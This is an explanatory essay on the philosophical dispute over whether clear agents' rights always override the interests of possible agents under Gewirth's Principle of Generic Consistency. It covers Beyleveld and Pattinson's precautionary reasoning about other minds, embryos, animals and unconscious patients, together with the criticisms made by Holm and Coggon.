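# Do the rights of clear agents always override the interests of possible agents?

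## The dispute and the ideas behind it

A health service pays to keep a permanently unconscious patient alive, and the same money could pay for another person's treatment. Some philosophers hold that moral rights belong to agents, meaning beings that act for purposes they have chosen. The person waiting for treatment plainly behaves like an agent, and although the unconscious patient does not, nobody can prove that the patient isn't one. The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson argue that agents therefore owe such a patient some protection as a precaution.

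In 2009 the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Coggon argued that this protection is worthless in practice, because a being that is clearly an agent always wins when it competes with one that only might be. Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that the outcome depends on what each stands to lose. If both would die without the money, the clear agent comes first. If the possible agent would die but the clear agent would only go without dental care, the two losses must be weighed before anyone can say who should get the money.

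Holm and Coggon present the clear agent's constant victory as a defect in Beyleveld and Pattinson's view, not as a result they recommend. In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds* (2010), Beyleveld and Pattinson quote them as writing that the possible agent's rights "must yield" in practice, so that the view fails "to provide a useful tool for guiding action". Holm and Coggon call it a "redundant token gesture" to say that the losing side deserved protection. They object that someone who accepts the precautionary duties will decide every conflict just as someone who rejects them would.

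### Gewirth's principle

Both sides argue about how to apply a theory that the American philosopher Alan Gewirth set out in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, report that he defines an agent as a being that voluntarily pursues purposes it has freely chosen. A being with the capacity and disposition to do this also counts, so a person in an ordinary sleep is still an agent. Gewirth chose this definition, rather than deriving it from observation of human beings, because questions about what one may or ought to do arise only for a being that can direct its behaviour towards its own purposes, and it makes sense to address rules only to such a being. The definition doesn't depend on species or biology, so a robot could be an agent and a living human being might not be one.

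The definition does not presuppose free will either. *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (Beyleveld, 2011) treats behaviour as voluntary if the agent feels that they cause it, whether or not determinism is true. The theory does require agents to be vulnerable, since rights would be useless to a being that nothing could harm.

From this starting point Gewirth derives what he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, or PGC, which tells every agent to respect both its own generic rights and those of anyone whom its action affects. Generic rights are rights to what any agent needs in order to act, or to act successfully, whatever its purposes. The derivation runs entirely inside the agent's own point of view. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives, it goes roughly as follows:

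1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the thin sense that I think it worth achieving. A burglar thinks this of his burglary.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom (control of my behaviour by my own unforced choice) and well-being (the abilities and resources that successful action takes). I must therefore regard both as goods that I cannot do without.
3. Since I must have them, other people should not interfere with my having them.
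4. To hold this is to claim a right to freedom and well-being.
5. I make the claim simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

Beyleveld defends the last step with an agent named Albert. Suppose Albert says that he has these rights only because he is male, or tall, or called Albert. He implies that without that feature he would still be an agent but would lack the rights. But by step 4, no agent can deny having them without contradicting its own agency. Albert therefore has to base his claim on agency alone, which other agents have too.

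The argument is meant to show that every agent must think that agents have rights or else contradict itself. Strictly, this does not establish that agents do have rights. Gewirth thought it was enough, because a rational agent has no better guide to what it ought to do than what logic requires it to accept that it ought to do.

Many philosophers reject the argument, and much of the criticism targets its step from a self-interested claim to a moral duty towards others. Bauhn (2024) collects the main objections in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*. James Sterba and E. J. Bond objected that generalising a self-interested claim yields only generalised self-interest: each of us has reason to guard our own freedom but no duty to respect anyone else's. Christopher McMahon could not see why my needing something should give anyone else a reason to help me keep it. Bernard Williams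 and Virginia Held worried instead that nobody is merely a rational agent, so a theory about what such an agent must claim is not about real people.

In his version, R. M. Hare said that if I tell other people what they prudentially ought to do, I must be talking about their interests and not mine. Gewirth replied that Hare had misplaced "prudentially": the agent speaks out of concern for its own interests, but says that others ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone. Bauhn, who defends Gewirth, adds that a prudent person knows her purposes will change, so she has reason to think of herself as an agent in general and to protect what any agent needs. This explains why she would claim freedom and well-being and not, say, a personal trainer for climbing the Matterhorn. It is less clear that it answers McMahon, since a person can care about what every agent needs, because she is one,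 and still ask why another agent's need should bind her.

Beyleveld acknowledges that the scepticism is widespread and offers a shorter argument. It keeps only the opening stage of Gewirth's, which holds that an agent ought, for its own purposes, to defend what it generically needs. Beyleveld argues that anyone who accepts this stage, and is committed to treating other people's need for these things as if it were their own, must also accept the PGC. He thinks that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 contains the same commitment. People unconvinced by Gewirth's full argument can accept this one, but the PGC then binds them only as firmly as the commitment to impartiality does.

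### Generic rights and their ranking

Generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. They forbid interference, and they also require others to help when an agent cannot secure these goods alone and the helper would give up nothing comparable. The principle applies to a hospital budget only because of this duty to help, since a patient may go without treatment even though no one has interfered with them.

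Gewirth ranks the goods that make up well-being by how much action depends on them. Basic goods are the preconditions of acting at all, and life, health, food and shelter are among them. Nonsubtractive goods keep an agent's capacity for action from shrinking. An agent loses a good of this kind when someone robs it or breaks a promise to it. Additive goods, such as education and income, enlarge the capacity. When rights conflict, the right to the more needed good takes priority: if I can save a drowning child only by ruining my clothes, the Internet Encyclopedia's entry explains, I have a duty to ruin them, because life is a basic good and undamaged property a nonsubtractive one. The entry applies the same reasoning to taxes that pay for poor people's basic healthcare. Such taxes are justified because healthcare matters more to successful action than untouched wealth does, and the fact that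 the poor usually outnumber the rich plays no part. (Gewirth has separate rules for people who attack the rights of others, and for institutions such as courts.)

This ranking applies directly to conflicts between two clear agents, since both hold the rights in full. Beyleveld and Pattinson extend it to beings that only might be agents. Such a being has generic interests, which are interests in the things it would have a right to if it were an agent. They point out that life is the same thing for an embryo whether or not the embryo is an agent, so one can say what it would lose by dying and how high that loss ranks. How much the loss should count, given the doubt about whether the embryo is an agent, is a separate question.

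### Clear agents and possible agents

The PGC gives rights to all agents, but it doesn't specify which beings are agents. Being an agent partly means having a certain kind of mind. I know directly that I am an agent. Beyleveld and Pattinson wrote in their 2000 essay that, for anyone else, the best I can do is model how an agent would behave and compare the other being with that model. Most human beings match the model, but so would a mindless automaton with the right program. Further observation would not expose the automaton, because behaviour is evidence of a mind only under assumptions that observation cannot test. This is the old philosophical problem of other minds.

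A sceptic can concede that Gewirth has proved his Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) but object that, for all she knows, she is the only agent, so the principle never obliges her to do anything for anyone. Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that the same doubt would undermine every other moral theory equally. Their main answer is precautionary. Wrongly treating an agent as a mere thing violates the PGC, while the opposite mistake does not, so an agent that takes the principle seriously must guard against the first mistake.

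The terms in this argument describe how a being appears, because nobody can know what it really is. A clear agent, called an "ostensible agent" in the literature, behaves as an agent would, so other agents must treat it as one. A possible agent, or "non-ostensible agent", does not clearly behave like an agent, but nobody can show that it isn't one. Calling a being a clear agent is a practical judgment, and the being might still be an automaton.

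In their 2010 reply, Beyleveld and Pattinson sort beings by how closely their behaviour approaches an agent's. Normal adult humans are clear agents, and so would be androids as sophisticated as those in the film *Blade Runner*. Next come beings whose behaviour leaves the matter uncertain, including dolphins, whales, non-human primates, some birds and young children who are only beginning to communicate. Dogs, cats and pigs fall lower, along with plants, bacteria and computers with some self-regulating functions. Beyleveld and Pattinson judge that these have some of an agent's capacities, but too few. Rocks show none. Nobody can rule out that even a rock is an agent, but nobody knows what acting in its interest would be, so no duty to it arises.

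The unconscious patient has no settled place in this order. Beyleveld and Pattinson set aside people who once behaved like agents but no longer can, embryos and babies (who may later do so), and the dead, because it is unclear where these groups belong. The example that both critics and defenders use therefore concerns someone whose standing is doubtful even under the defenders' own scheme.

### The exchange from 2000 to 2025

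Beyleveld and Pattinson published their essay in 2000, in a collection on medical ethics. It contains both the answer to the sceptic and the claim that agents owe duties to beings that are not clearly agents, in proportion to the evidence that these beings might be agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson also correct Gewirth, who had held that young children, fetuses and animals have generic rights to a lesser degree. They reply that the holder of a right under the PGC must be able to waive its benefits, so a being too limited to waive anything cannot hold such rights even in part. It can still benefit from the duties of agents. Over the next decade the two developed the view separately and with others, notably in books that Beyleveld wrote with the legal theorist Roger Brownsword. One of these, *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), discusses the unconscious patient.

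Holm and Coggon published their criticism, *A Cautionary Note against "Precautionary Reasoning" in Action Guiding Morality*, in the journal *Ratio Juris* in 2009. Besides charging that possible agents always lose, they objected that Beyleveld and Pattinson had paid too little attention to when precaution is appropriate. They argued that it should require real uncertainty about whether something is an agent, not just a logical possibility. They also suspected a bias towards human beings. Pattinson and Beyleveld replied in the same journal in 2010. They spent much of the reply denying that they had ever held the thesis under attack, that one must treat as an agent everything that might logically be one. They also denied that their view contains any general rule favouring clear agents in conflicts with possible agents, and insisted on judging case by case.

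These two charges are opposed. If precaution obliged us to treat every conceivable agent as an agent, it would demand far too much, and Holm and Coggon say that it threatens to paralyse us with worries about killing bacteria. If possible agents always lose, it demands almost nothing whenever a clear agent's rights are at stake. A critic may press both charges as a dilemma, but Beyleveld and Pattinson can escape it if there is a workable middle position in which possible agents' interests always count for something and sometimes outweigh a clear agent's rights.

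The argument resumed after Pattinson (2023) defended the precautionary view again in *Law at the Frontiers of Biomedicine*. Durham University's *Professor Shaun Pattinson launches new book reflecting on the law* (2022) describes the book as applying a legal theory based on moral principle to future biomedical technologies that the present law of England and Wales is ill equipped to handle. Coggon (2025), this time writing without Holm, responded in *Minding the Epistemic Gap*, published in the journal *Clinical Ethics*. According to his abstract, the problem of other minds is a mistaken place to start, given what Pattinson goes on to claim about knowledge, and Pattinson's answers to earlier objections create new difficulties. This objection goes deeper than the one made in 2009. A view that always favours clear agents could be true even if it were little use in a conflict, but precautionary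 duties derived from a mistaken starting point would need another foundation before anyone could ask how much weight they carry. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2025) replied in *Moral Precaution and the Limits of Knowledge*, which the journal accepted in April 2025. They argue that Coggon has overlooked assumptions of his own and has not seen what follows from accepting the PGC as a principle that binds every agent unconditionally.

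## How the possibility of agency creates duties

Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000) note in *Precautionary Reasoning as a Link to Moral Action* that a sceptic who accepts Gewirth's PGC but doubts that other agents exist faces awkward consequences. To be consistent, she must stop telling anyone what to do, claim no rights against anyone and give up exchanging reasons with other beings. These consequences don't show that she is wrong, so they concede her doubt in full and argue that the PGC still governs her dealings with others.

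### Two possible mistakes

In a chapter for Dahlin, Garland and colleagues' *Festskrift till Elisabeth Rynning* (2023), Beyleveld and Pattinson present the argument through two characters, Agnes and Brian. With one step added from the 2000 essay, it goes like this:

1. Agnes knows that she is an agent, and the PGC binds her without exception.
2. Brian behaves just as an agent would, but Agnes has no way of finding out whether he is one.
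3. Suppose she treats him as an agent and he is really an automaton. She has restricted herself for nothing, but she has denied no agent its rights.
4. Suppose she treats him as a thing and he is really an agent. She has denied an agent its rights, and so has violated the PGC.
5. Taking an avoidable risk of violating the PGC is itself a violation of it.
6. Agnes can avoid this risk, because Brian's behaviour makes it possible to treat him as an agent. So she must.

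Step 5 comes from the 2000 essay, and most of the argument's force depends on this step. People ordinarily accept small risks of doing wrong for large benefits. For example, anyone who drives to work accepts some chance of killing a pedestrian. If the PGC allowed this, Agnes could estimate how likely Brian is to be an agent and discount his claims accordingly. Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that it doesn't, because nothing can justify violating a categorical principle. So however small the risk, Agnes must entirely disregard the possibility that Brian is an automaton and, for practical purposes, treat the probability that he is an agent as 1.

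They call this a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should live as if God exists because an infinite gain outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of winning it. Here an absolute prohibition takes the place of the infinite gain. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations*, also use the Wager to identify conditions under which precaution is valid, but they treat the resulting principle as a limiting case. They say it does not apply straightforwardly to the rule that courts should convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 2000 essay had applied the same reasoning more confidently, extending it to "innocent unless proven guilty". The later caution seems logically right to me, because acquitting a violent offender, like convicting an innocent person, can deprive agents of their rights.

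Other precautionary arguments about minds compare two harms. *Everything and nothing is conscious*, an article on which beings to presume conscious, describes an all-or-nothing approach that weighs the harm of treating a nonconscious being as conscious against the harm of the opposite mistake. When only Agnes and Brian are involved, Beyleveld and Pattinson don't need to measure anything, because only one of the mistakes violates the PGC. Little of this reasoning is specific to Gewirth. In *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*, Beyleveld says that it has the same form in any theory on which morality binds categorically and agency is both necessary and sufficient for full moral status. A theory that lets people trade a risk of wrongdoing against a benefit gives them no such reason to settle on exactly 1.

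### Duties without rights

Now suppose Agnes meets a pig. The pig does not behave like an agent, but this does not prove that it isn't one, just as Brian's behaviour does not prove that he is. It might be an agent that is somehow prevented from behaving like one. If the pig is an agent and Agnes treats it as a thing, she denies an agent its rights, so the argument seems to require her to treat the pig exactly as she treats Brian.

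In their 2010 reply, Beyleveld and Pattinson explain that treating a being as an agent means both granting it the generic rights and holding it to the matching duties. Nothing in a pig's behaviour gives Agnes a way to do either, so she can't treat it as an agent. Since "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to do so.

The obstacle concerning rights is waiver, the holder's power to release someone from a duty. Philosophers disagree about whether a right protects some benefit to its holder (the interest theory) or gives its holder control over someone else's duty (the will theory). Under the will theory, a patient who refuses a life-saving operation releases the surgeon from the duty to perform it. Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that generic rights must follow the will theory, because agents claim freedom and well-being as means to their own purposes, whatever these are. An agent must therefore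 be free to give up a protection when its purposes require it.

Agnes can still protect the pig by not hurting it and by helping it when it is in need. This gives the pig the benefits it would have if it held rights and chose to exercise them. But the pig cannot release her from these duties, so her protection is unavoidably paternalistic. If the pig is an agent, she still gives it less than its due, because she is deciding on its behalf. Precaution can therefore only reduce the risk of denying an agent its status when dealing with the pig, whereas it removes that risk with Brian.

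Beyleveld and Pattinson have changed the terms they use for the moral status of possible agents, but the resulting duties look the same. In 2010 they gave possible agents a moral status "but not rights". In the chapter for Dahlin and colleagues, they say that possible agents have inalienable "interest rights", which, unlike generic rights, do not depend on the holder's will.

The 2000 essay uses conflicts between two possible agents to determine how much these duties weigh. Suppose Agnes must fail either a dolphin or an earthworm in the same way. If the dolphin is more likely to be an agent, failing it is more likely to deny an agent its status, so she should fail the earthworm. Beyleveld and Pattinson call this a criterion of avoiding more probable harm, and conclude from it that a being's moral status is proportional to the probability that it is an agent. A clear agent has a status of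 1, and a possible agent has a status between 0 and 1 that depends on how much of an agent's behaviour it displays.

The criterion does not support so strong a conclusion, because it implies only that the more probable agent has the higher status. If status were the square of the probability, the dolphin would still rank above the earthworm, but a being with a one-half probability of being an agent would have a status of only one quarter. Beyleveld concedes in a note that this kind of reasoning ranks beings by how probable their agency is but does not establish how much more probable one being's agency is than another's. A ranking is enough to choose between the dolphin and the earthworm when both stand to lose the same thing.

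### The proviso

On its own, step 5 would forbid Agnes to drive. Beyleveld and Pattinson avoid this result by adding a condition each time they state the duty. Agnes must avoid the risk of wronging an agent unless avoiding it conflicts with a more important requirement of the PGC.

The condition becomes necessary once a third party is involved. Suppose Agnes has one dose of a medicine, and a possible agent and a clear agent, Carl, both need it. If she gives it to the possible agent, and that being is not an agent, her mistake deprives Carl of something he had a right to. Step 3's assumption that mistaken generosity harms no agent is therefore false in this case.

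Precautionary principles without such a condition can become impossible to follow. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* examines a principle that forbids any action that people reasonably fear will seriously harm beings of full moral status, even if nobody can show that the beings have that status. Acting and not acting may both raise this fear, and the principle then forbids both. The article adds that this problem need not defeat the principle, since defenders of other precautionary principles have tried to specify more carefully when precaution applies.

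The answer now depends on what makes one requirement "more important" than another. It could be the moral status of the being it protects, in which case Carl's claims would come first however little he stood to lose. It could also be what each side stands to lose, adjusted for the doubt about agency. The 2000 essay leaves the weighing of costs to future work, but one sentence in it suggests that moral status decides. Discussing pregnancy, Beyleveld and Pattinson write that duties to the mother "will outweigh any duties in relation to the fetus in case of conflict". Beyleveld similarly says that the duty to help an embryo develop holds unless it directly conflicts with protection owed to beings of equal or higher moral status.

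Beyleveld's chapter also contains a "needs calculus", which takes account of how severe the harm to each party would be as well as how probable it is that each is an agent. This is his most detailed statement of how to settle conflicts, and it would not include severity if the probability of agency alone decided them. Holm and Coggon's conclusion that the clear agent always wins is a fair reading of those two sentences on their own, but the 2010 denial of any general rule for clear agents fits the calculus better than it fits the sentences.

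### Four levels of behaviour

The order in which Beyleveld and Pattinson place beings has four levels, and what agents can do for a being depends on its level.

| Level | Behaviour | Examples | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly that of an agent | "Normal" adult humans; robots like those in *Blade Runner* or *I, Robot*; hypothetical animals or plants that behave like agents | Grant all the generic rights and impose all the duties |
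| 2 | Possibly that of an agent | Children who are starting to communicate; dolphins; whales; non-human primates; some birds | Protect the being's interests; it is unclear whether they can grant it rights or fairly impose duties on it |
| 3 | Includes some of an agent's capacities, but not enough | Dogs, cats, pigs, horses, cattle, sheep, earthworms, plants, bacteria; computers with some self-regulating functions | Protect the being's interests, without granting rights or imposing duties |
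| 4 | Shows none of an agent's capacities | Rocks | Nothing, because nobody can tell what would protect the being |

The levels reflect what Agnes can do for a being, not what she knows about its mind. On the sceptic's premises, she knows as little about another adult's mind as about a rock's.

Levels 2 and 3 allow for differences of degree, which Beyleveld helps to specify by classifying behaviour. All living things show the patterned behaviour of organisms. Some also behave as if feeling or desire moves them, and some learn from experience. Agents' behaviour is also guided by values. Beyleveld also takes into account biological structures that correlate with these capacities, especially a nervous system and a brain. How to classify a species is therefore partly a scientific question, as Beyleveld and Pattinson acknowledge about their own judgment that dogs and cats are not clear agents.

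Patients in a persistent vegetative state, embryos, babies and the dead remain outside the levels. A corpse shows no more sign of agency than a rock, but Beyleveld and Pattinson allow that a surviving spirit, if one exists, might still be a clear agent.

Beyleveld and Pattinson do not say where embryos rank, but they explain why an embryo's potential should count for something. Agnes must try to imagine how the embryo could already be an agent but unable to show it. In one story, an agent's soul has passed into a new body (metempsychosis) and is locked inside, unable to use it. The story is far-fetched, but Beyleveld and Pattinson think it is more plausible for a being whose species develops the behaviour of agents than for one whose species never does. Beyleveld answers the objection that nobody remembers being in the womb by suggesting that birth might cause amnesia. He says such stories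 only have to be possibly true. According to the 2010 account, a status that rests on them alone is extremely minimal.

The embryo's potential matters here only as evidence that it may be an agent. Klaus Steigleder, a philosopher who also works with Gewirth's theory, argued that an agent who values its own agency must give some value to the potential for agency in others. Beyleveld replies that a being with the mere potential to become an agent is, by definition, not yet an agent. An agent can therefore deny that mere potential confers moral status without contradicting its own agency.

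Holm and Coggon liken the precautionary view to that of the legal philosopher John Finnis, who gives every human being full moral status because all humans share a radical capacity for choice. Beyleveld and Pattinson reject the comparison. They say that being a potential agent could give an embryo only potential rights, and they claim no more than a minimal status for it.

### Gewirth's Principle of Proportionality

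Gewirth had already argued for much the same protections without appealing to doubt about whether a being is an agent. Under his Principle of Proportionality, when a quality that justifies certain rights comes in degrees, a being has those rights in proportion to how much of the quality it has. A being that is halfway to agency therefore has the generic rights by half. On this view, a young child would have partial rights even if we knew everything about the child's mind.

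Beyleveld and Pattinson deny that Gewirth's principle is true as he states it. A right that varies with a quality need not vary in proportion to it, and some rights do not vary at all because they have a threshold. For example, a citizen of forty has no more of a vote than one of twenty, and a child of nine does not have half a vote. The principle holds only where having less of the quality than the full right requires can still justify part of the right. Generic rights do not meet this condition, because only a being with all the capacities of an agent can waive them.

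Gewirth might retreat to the claim that partial agents have "quasi-generic rights", meaning protections that they cannot waive. The reply is that a principle about how much of something a being has cannot change what kind of thing it has. An unwaivable protection differs in kind from a generic right, so no amount of such protection amounts to part of a generic right. Beyleveld calls the inference a "fallacy of disparateness", a term Gewirth himself introduced.

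Beyleveld's own argument ends with unwaivable protections for the same beings, so he has to explain why he is not making the same mistake. He answers that Gewirth protects a being because it is partly an agent, whereas precaution protects it because it might be a complete agent. If it is, it has generic rights in full but cannot exercise them, and the protections guard those rights on its behalf.

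In practice, the two approaches reach similar conclusions. Gewirth held that a fetus's rights are minimal compared with its mother's and grow stronger during pregnancy, and Beyleveld and Pattinson agree with both points if "duties of protection" replaces "rights". But for Gewirth, killing a partial agent violates a lesser right, whereas under precaution, killing a possible agent violates either a full right to life or no right. Uncertainty about which is true weakens the duty to protect the possible agent, but does not reduce the loss if it is an agent.

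### The charge that bare possibility is too weak

Holm and Coggon doubt that anyone can act on such remote possibilities. They write that even a sincere judge will struggle to know "what serves the interests of an embryo or a computer or a brick". Beyleveld and Pattinson agree about the brick, because precaution applies only to the extent that someone can meaningfully act on it. Agnes can act on it with an embryo, since she can end or spare its life. Whether she can do so with a computer depends on what the machine can do, and one that behaved like the talking car in the TV series *Knight Rider* would have a serious claim to be a clear agent.

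Beyleveld and Pattinson also question Holm and Coggon's demand for "real uncertainty". Holm and Coggon give no examples of it, so Beyleveld and Pattinson guess that they would find it in chimpanzees and dolphins but not in rocks. They reply that drawing this line requires already treating behaviour as evidence of a mind, which the sceptic refuses to do. The reply is fair within an argument with the sceptic, but most people are not sceptics of this kind. Someone who takes behaviour as ordinary evidence of a mind can accept both the line and some version of precaution.

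In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword defend acting on thin evidence outside the debate about agency, in the regulation of technology. They consider regulators who know only that the probability of a harm is above 0 and below 1. They argue that preventing the harm is rational if the regulators judge that the harm would be worse than needlessly losing the technology's benefits. Like the proviso, this requires the regulators to count what precaution gives up.

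Beyleveld and Pattinson's account of fear is difficult to apply to moral status. On their account, a regulator fears a harm only if she neither believes nor disbelieves that it will happen, and it is irrational to guard against a harm she believes will not happen. Many people believe that an embryo is not an agent, so they do not fear wronging it. Beyleveld and Pattinson would presumably answer that the PGC forbids acting on that belief because it rests on untestable assumptions. The duty would then rest on the limits of what anyone can know, and it would bind even people who have no doubt.

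### What precautionary status measures

Holm and Coggon object to the scale itself. They point out that a being either is an agent or is not, and that our assessment of its behaviour cannot change which it is. They write that the chances of its being an agent "are not affected by the assessment of ostensible characteristics". If so, a dolphin's cleverness is no reason to rank it above an earthworm.

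Beyleveld and Pattinson grant that a possible agent's behaviour has no bearing on the objective probability that it is an agent. They call precautionary probability a "construct" that agents need in order to guard proportionately against violating the PGC. Agnes therefore assigns the weight that this report calls precautionary status for practical purposes. Nobody could measure how often beings like the dolphin turn out to be agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson suggest gauging the weight by how easily one can imagine that the being is an agent, which depends on its observable characteristics. Ultimately they tie the weight to the range of generic interests that one can intelligibly protect. They admit that these ideas are vague.

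This answers the objection as Holm and Coggon put it, since it involves no claim that a dolphin's behaviour affects what the dolphin is. But it weakens the argument for ranking possible agents. Agnes was supposed to fail the earthworm rather than the dolphin because failing the dolphin was *more likely* to deny an agent its status. If the probabilities are constructs, nothing shows that failing the dolphin really is more likely to do this.

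The 2010 reply instead bases the ranking on the claim that agents can do more to protect a being that displays more of an agent's capacities. This explains why Agnes has more kinds of duty to a dolphin than to an earthworm. It explains less clearly why her duty to preserve the dolphin's life should be weightier, since she can spare either animal's life completely. Beyleveld and Pattinson can argue that if the full range of an agent's behaviour must count as sufficient evidence of agency, it would be arbitrary to give part of that range no weight. This argument supports some ordering by behaviour, but it does not show that status must rise in proportion to the behaviour displayed.

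A more familiar approach uses ordinary probabilities. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) assesses several ways to treat beings that may or may not be sentient, or able to feel. One option is to multiply one's subjective probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Anyone who takes behaviour as evidence of sentience then has a reason to give a dolphin more weight than an earthworm. Beyleveld and Pattinson cannot use that reason while they agree with the sceptic that behaviour is evidence of a mind only on untestable assumptions.

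### The 2025 dispute over the starting point

Coggon's 2025 objection that Pattinson starts in the wrong place, given Pattinson's later claims about knowledge, seems to concern this concession. The mismatch is probably in the move from total doubt to judgments of probability. Pattinson starts by denying that Agnes can know anything about other minds, but later claims that a dolphin is more probably an agent than an embryo. That ranking needs some support other than behaviour if her doubt is as deep as the sceptic claims. If behaviour is good enough evidence for the ranking, it is hard to see why the argument had to begin with scepticism.

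In the abstract of their reply to Coggon, Beyleveld and Pattinson question his assumptions. They say that much of bioethics takes for granted that people share some core moral intuitions and can easily recognise most or all humans as having incontestable moral status. On these assumptions, debate about moral status needs to cover only the remaining cases, such as animals and embryos. They claim that the PGC requires none of these assumptions.

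The reply gives a reason to begin with doubt about everyone. If Agnes cannot assume that Brian counts, she needs an argument for treating him as an agent, and that argument also has consequences for the pig. The reply also shows that the case depends heavily on the PGC. Someone who rejects that principle, or accepts it only as one consideration among others, has no categorical duty to eliminate the risk of wronging Brian and may prefer to start from ordinary evidence about minds. A person who accepts it without exception has a strong reason to give Brian a status of 1, but still needs the constructed scale to decide how far below 1 the pig should fall.

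## How case-by-case weighing decides a conflict

Agnes doesn't always need to know how far below 1 the pig's status falls. Suppose the pig and Carl are both drowning and she can pull only one out. Carl's status is 1 and the pig's is lower, so she saves Carl, whether the pig's status is 0.9 or 0.001. The size of the gap matters when the two stand to lose different things, for example if the pig will drown but Carl will only lose his coat.

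### When both stand to lose the same thing

The pig and Carl, both drowning, are in a same-interest conflict. Beyleveld and Pattinson call this a "one-variable conflict" because the two sides differ only in status. Agnes can settle it just by ranking the two by status.

The ranking rests on the criterion of avoidance of more probable harm, which Beyleveld and Pattinson set out in their 2000 essay. Suppose Agnes cannot avoid doing a certain thing to either X or Z. If doing it to Z is more likely to cause a given harm than doing it to X, she ought to do it to X. They apply this to moral status as follows:

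1. Let the act be failing to carry out a particular duty of protection, such as the duty to preserve a being's life. Let the harm be mistakenly denying that being the status of an agent.
2. The more probable it is that a being is an agent, the more likely Agnes is to cause this harm by failing it.
3. So if she must fail one of two beings in this duty, she ought to fail the one that is less probably an agent.

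The argument compares two possible agents, such as the dolphin and the earthworm. It extends easily to Carl, because precaution already requires Agnes to treat the probability that he is an agent as 1, and the probability for any possible agent is below 1.

Any difference in status is enough to decide the conflict. A being whose behaviour fell just short of Carl's would lose to him as surely as an earthworm would. Some people will find this harsh when a life is at stake, and may prefer a lottery that gives each being a chance of rescue in proportion to its status. The criterion rules out a lottery because it would sometimes lead Agnes to fail the being that is more likely to be an agent.

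Beyleveld considers a case in which a pregnant woman and her fetus cannot both survive. Without an abortion, the woman will almost certainly die and the fetus will almost certainly live. With one, she will almost certainly live, and nobody except the fetus will suffer significant harm. Beyleveld admits that this scenario is unreal, but he chooses it because both sides face the same loss with the same likelihood, so they differ only in the probability that each is an agent. This probability is 1 for the woman but below 1 for the fetus, and he thinks it is very far below 1 at every stage of pregnancy. The abortion must therefore go ahead, unless the woman chooses otherwise.

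She can choose otherwise because she holds generic rights and can waive the protection they give her, including the protection of her life. But her death might harm other people, and Beyleveld says that their claims still need to be considered.

The fetus's status grows during pregnancy, but in this case the growth never changes the outcome. Nor does the fetus benefit if the woman is not a clear agent herself. In a note to the 2000 essay, Beyleveld and Pattinson say that she will still always display more of an agent's characteristics than the fetus does. This seems too strong, because a permanently unconscious woman may display no more of them than a fetus near birth. Beyleveld and Pattinson later said they did not know where to rank such patients.

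In same-interest conflicts, then, Holm and Coggon are right that the possible agent always yields to the clear agent, and Beyleveld and Pattinson agree. The fetus's status can still matter in these conflicts, because Beyleveld requires Agnes to compare all the actions open to her, which may include more than aborting or not aborting. If a treatment would save both lives with little extra burden on the woman, the fetus's status gives her doctor a reason to use it. A doctor who gave the fetus no status would have reason to use it only for the sake of the woman or other people.

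### Other things being equal

Beyleveld and Pattinson wrote in their 2000 essay that duties to the mother outweigh "any duties in relation to the fetus", without limiting her priority to cases in which both lives are at stake. Taken literally, this gives her priority even when the fetus would die and she would otherwise lose only a little income. The sentence comes shortly after a summary of Gewirth, who held that a mother's generic rights override those of her fetus whenever the two conflict, and it restates his conclusion in terms of duties. Anyone who learned about the precautionary view from this sentence would expect the clear agent to have priority in every conflict.

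A few pages earlier, however, Beyleveld and Pattinson introduce their criterion with the words "All other things being equal". They omit this qualification when they conclude that duties to those who are more probably agents take precedence over duties to those who are less probably agents. In his own chapter, Beyleveld gives the same derivation in almost the same words but repeats the qualification in the conclusion.

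Because of the clause, the conclusion ranks two beings only when Agnes would fail either of them in the same way. Without it, every duty to Carl would outrank every duty to the pig, so Agnes would have to rescue Carl's coat rather than the drowning pig.

The derivation supports only the narrower conclusion, because it compares failing Z in a particular duty with failing X in that same duty. This restriction is easy to miss because the harm is defined as denying a being the status of an agent, which does not come in degrees. Agnes denies Carl's status if she treats his life as nothing, and arguably also if she treats his claim to his coat as nothing. If this denial is the only harm that counts, the comparison depends only on the probability of agency and not on the size of each loss, so Carl wins whatever is at stake. Holm and Coggon could fairly say that this part of the argument points towards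 their conclusion.

Beyleveld and Pattinson can reply that Agnes can sometimes let Carl lose something without denying his status. If she knew that the pig was an agent, Gewirth's ranking of goods would place the pig's life above Carl's coat, and Carl could not complain that saving the pig violated his rights. Whether she wrongs Carl by letting his coat go therefore depends partly on what the pig stands to lose, not only on the probability that each is an agent.

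There were also signs in 2000 that Beyleveld and Pattinson intended the narrower conclusion. They say in a note that agents need not do everything they possibly can for a possible agent, "as all things are often not equal". The note refers readers to Beyleveld's chapter for some of the complications, and that chapter contains the needs calculus, which allows for severity. Holm and Coggon discuss an argument about the embryo's potential that begins immediately after the calculus in the same chapter.

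Beyleveld argues that the embryo has moral status of its own, and that agents must therefore accept whatever duties to it the needs calculus requires. Only duties that go beyond these depend on their consent. He also says that a woman who wants to harm her embryo needs a justification, which must come from applying the calculus. She would not need one if her rights automatically overrode the embryo's interests. An earlier sentence in his chapter is misleading when read alone, because it seems to give clear agents this automatic priority. While discussing laws that would protect embryos because some citizens, such as Catholics, want them protected, he says that no being may receive protections that override the generic rights of agents who do not consent. At that point he has not yet introduced precaution and is assuming that the embryo has no moral status of its own. He revises this claim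 after arguing that the embryo does have moral status.

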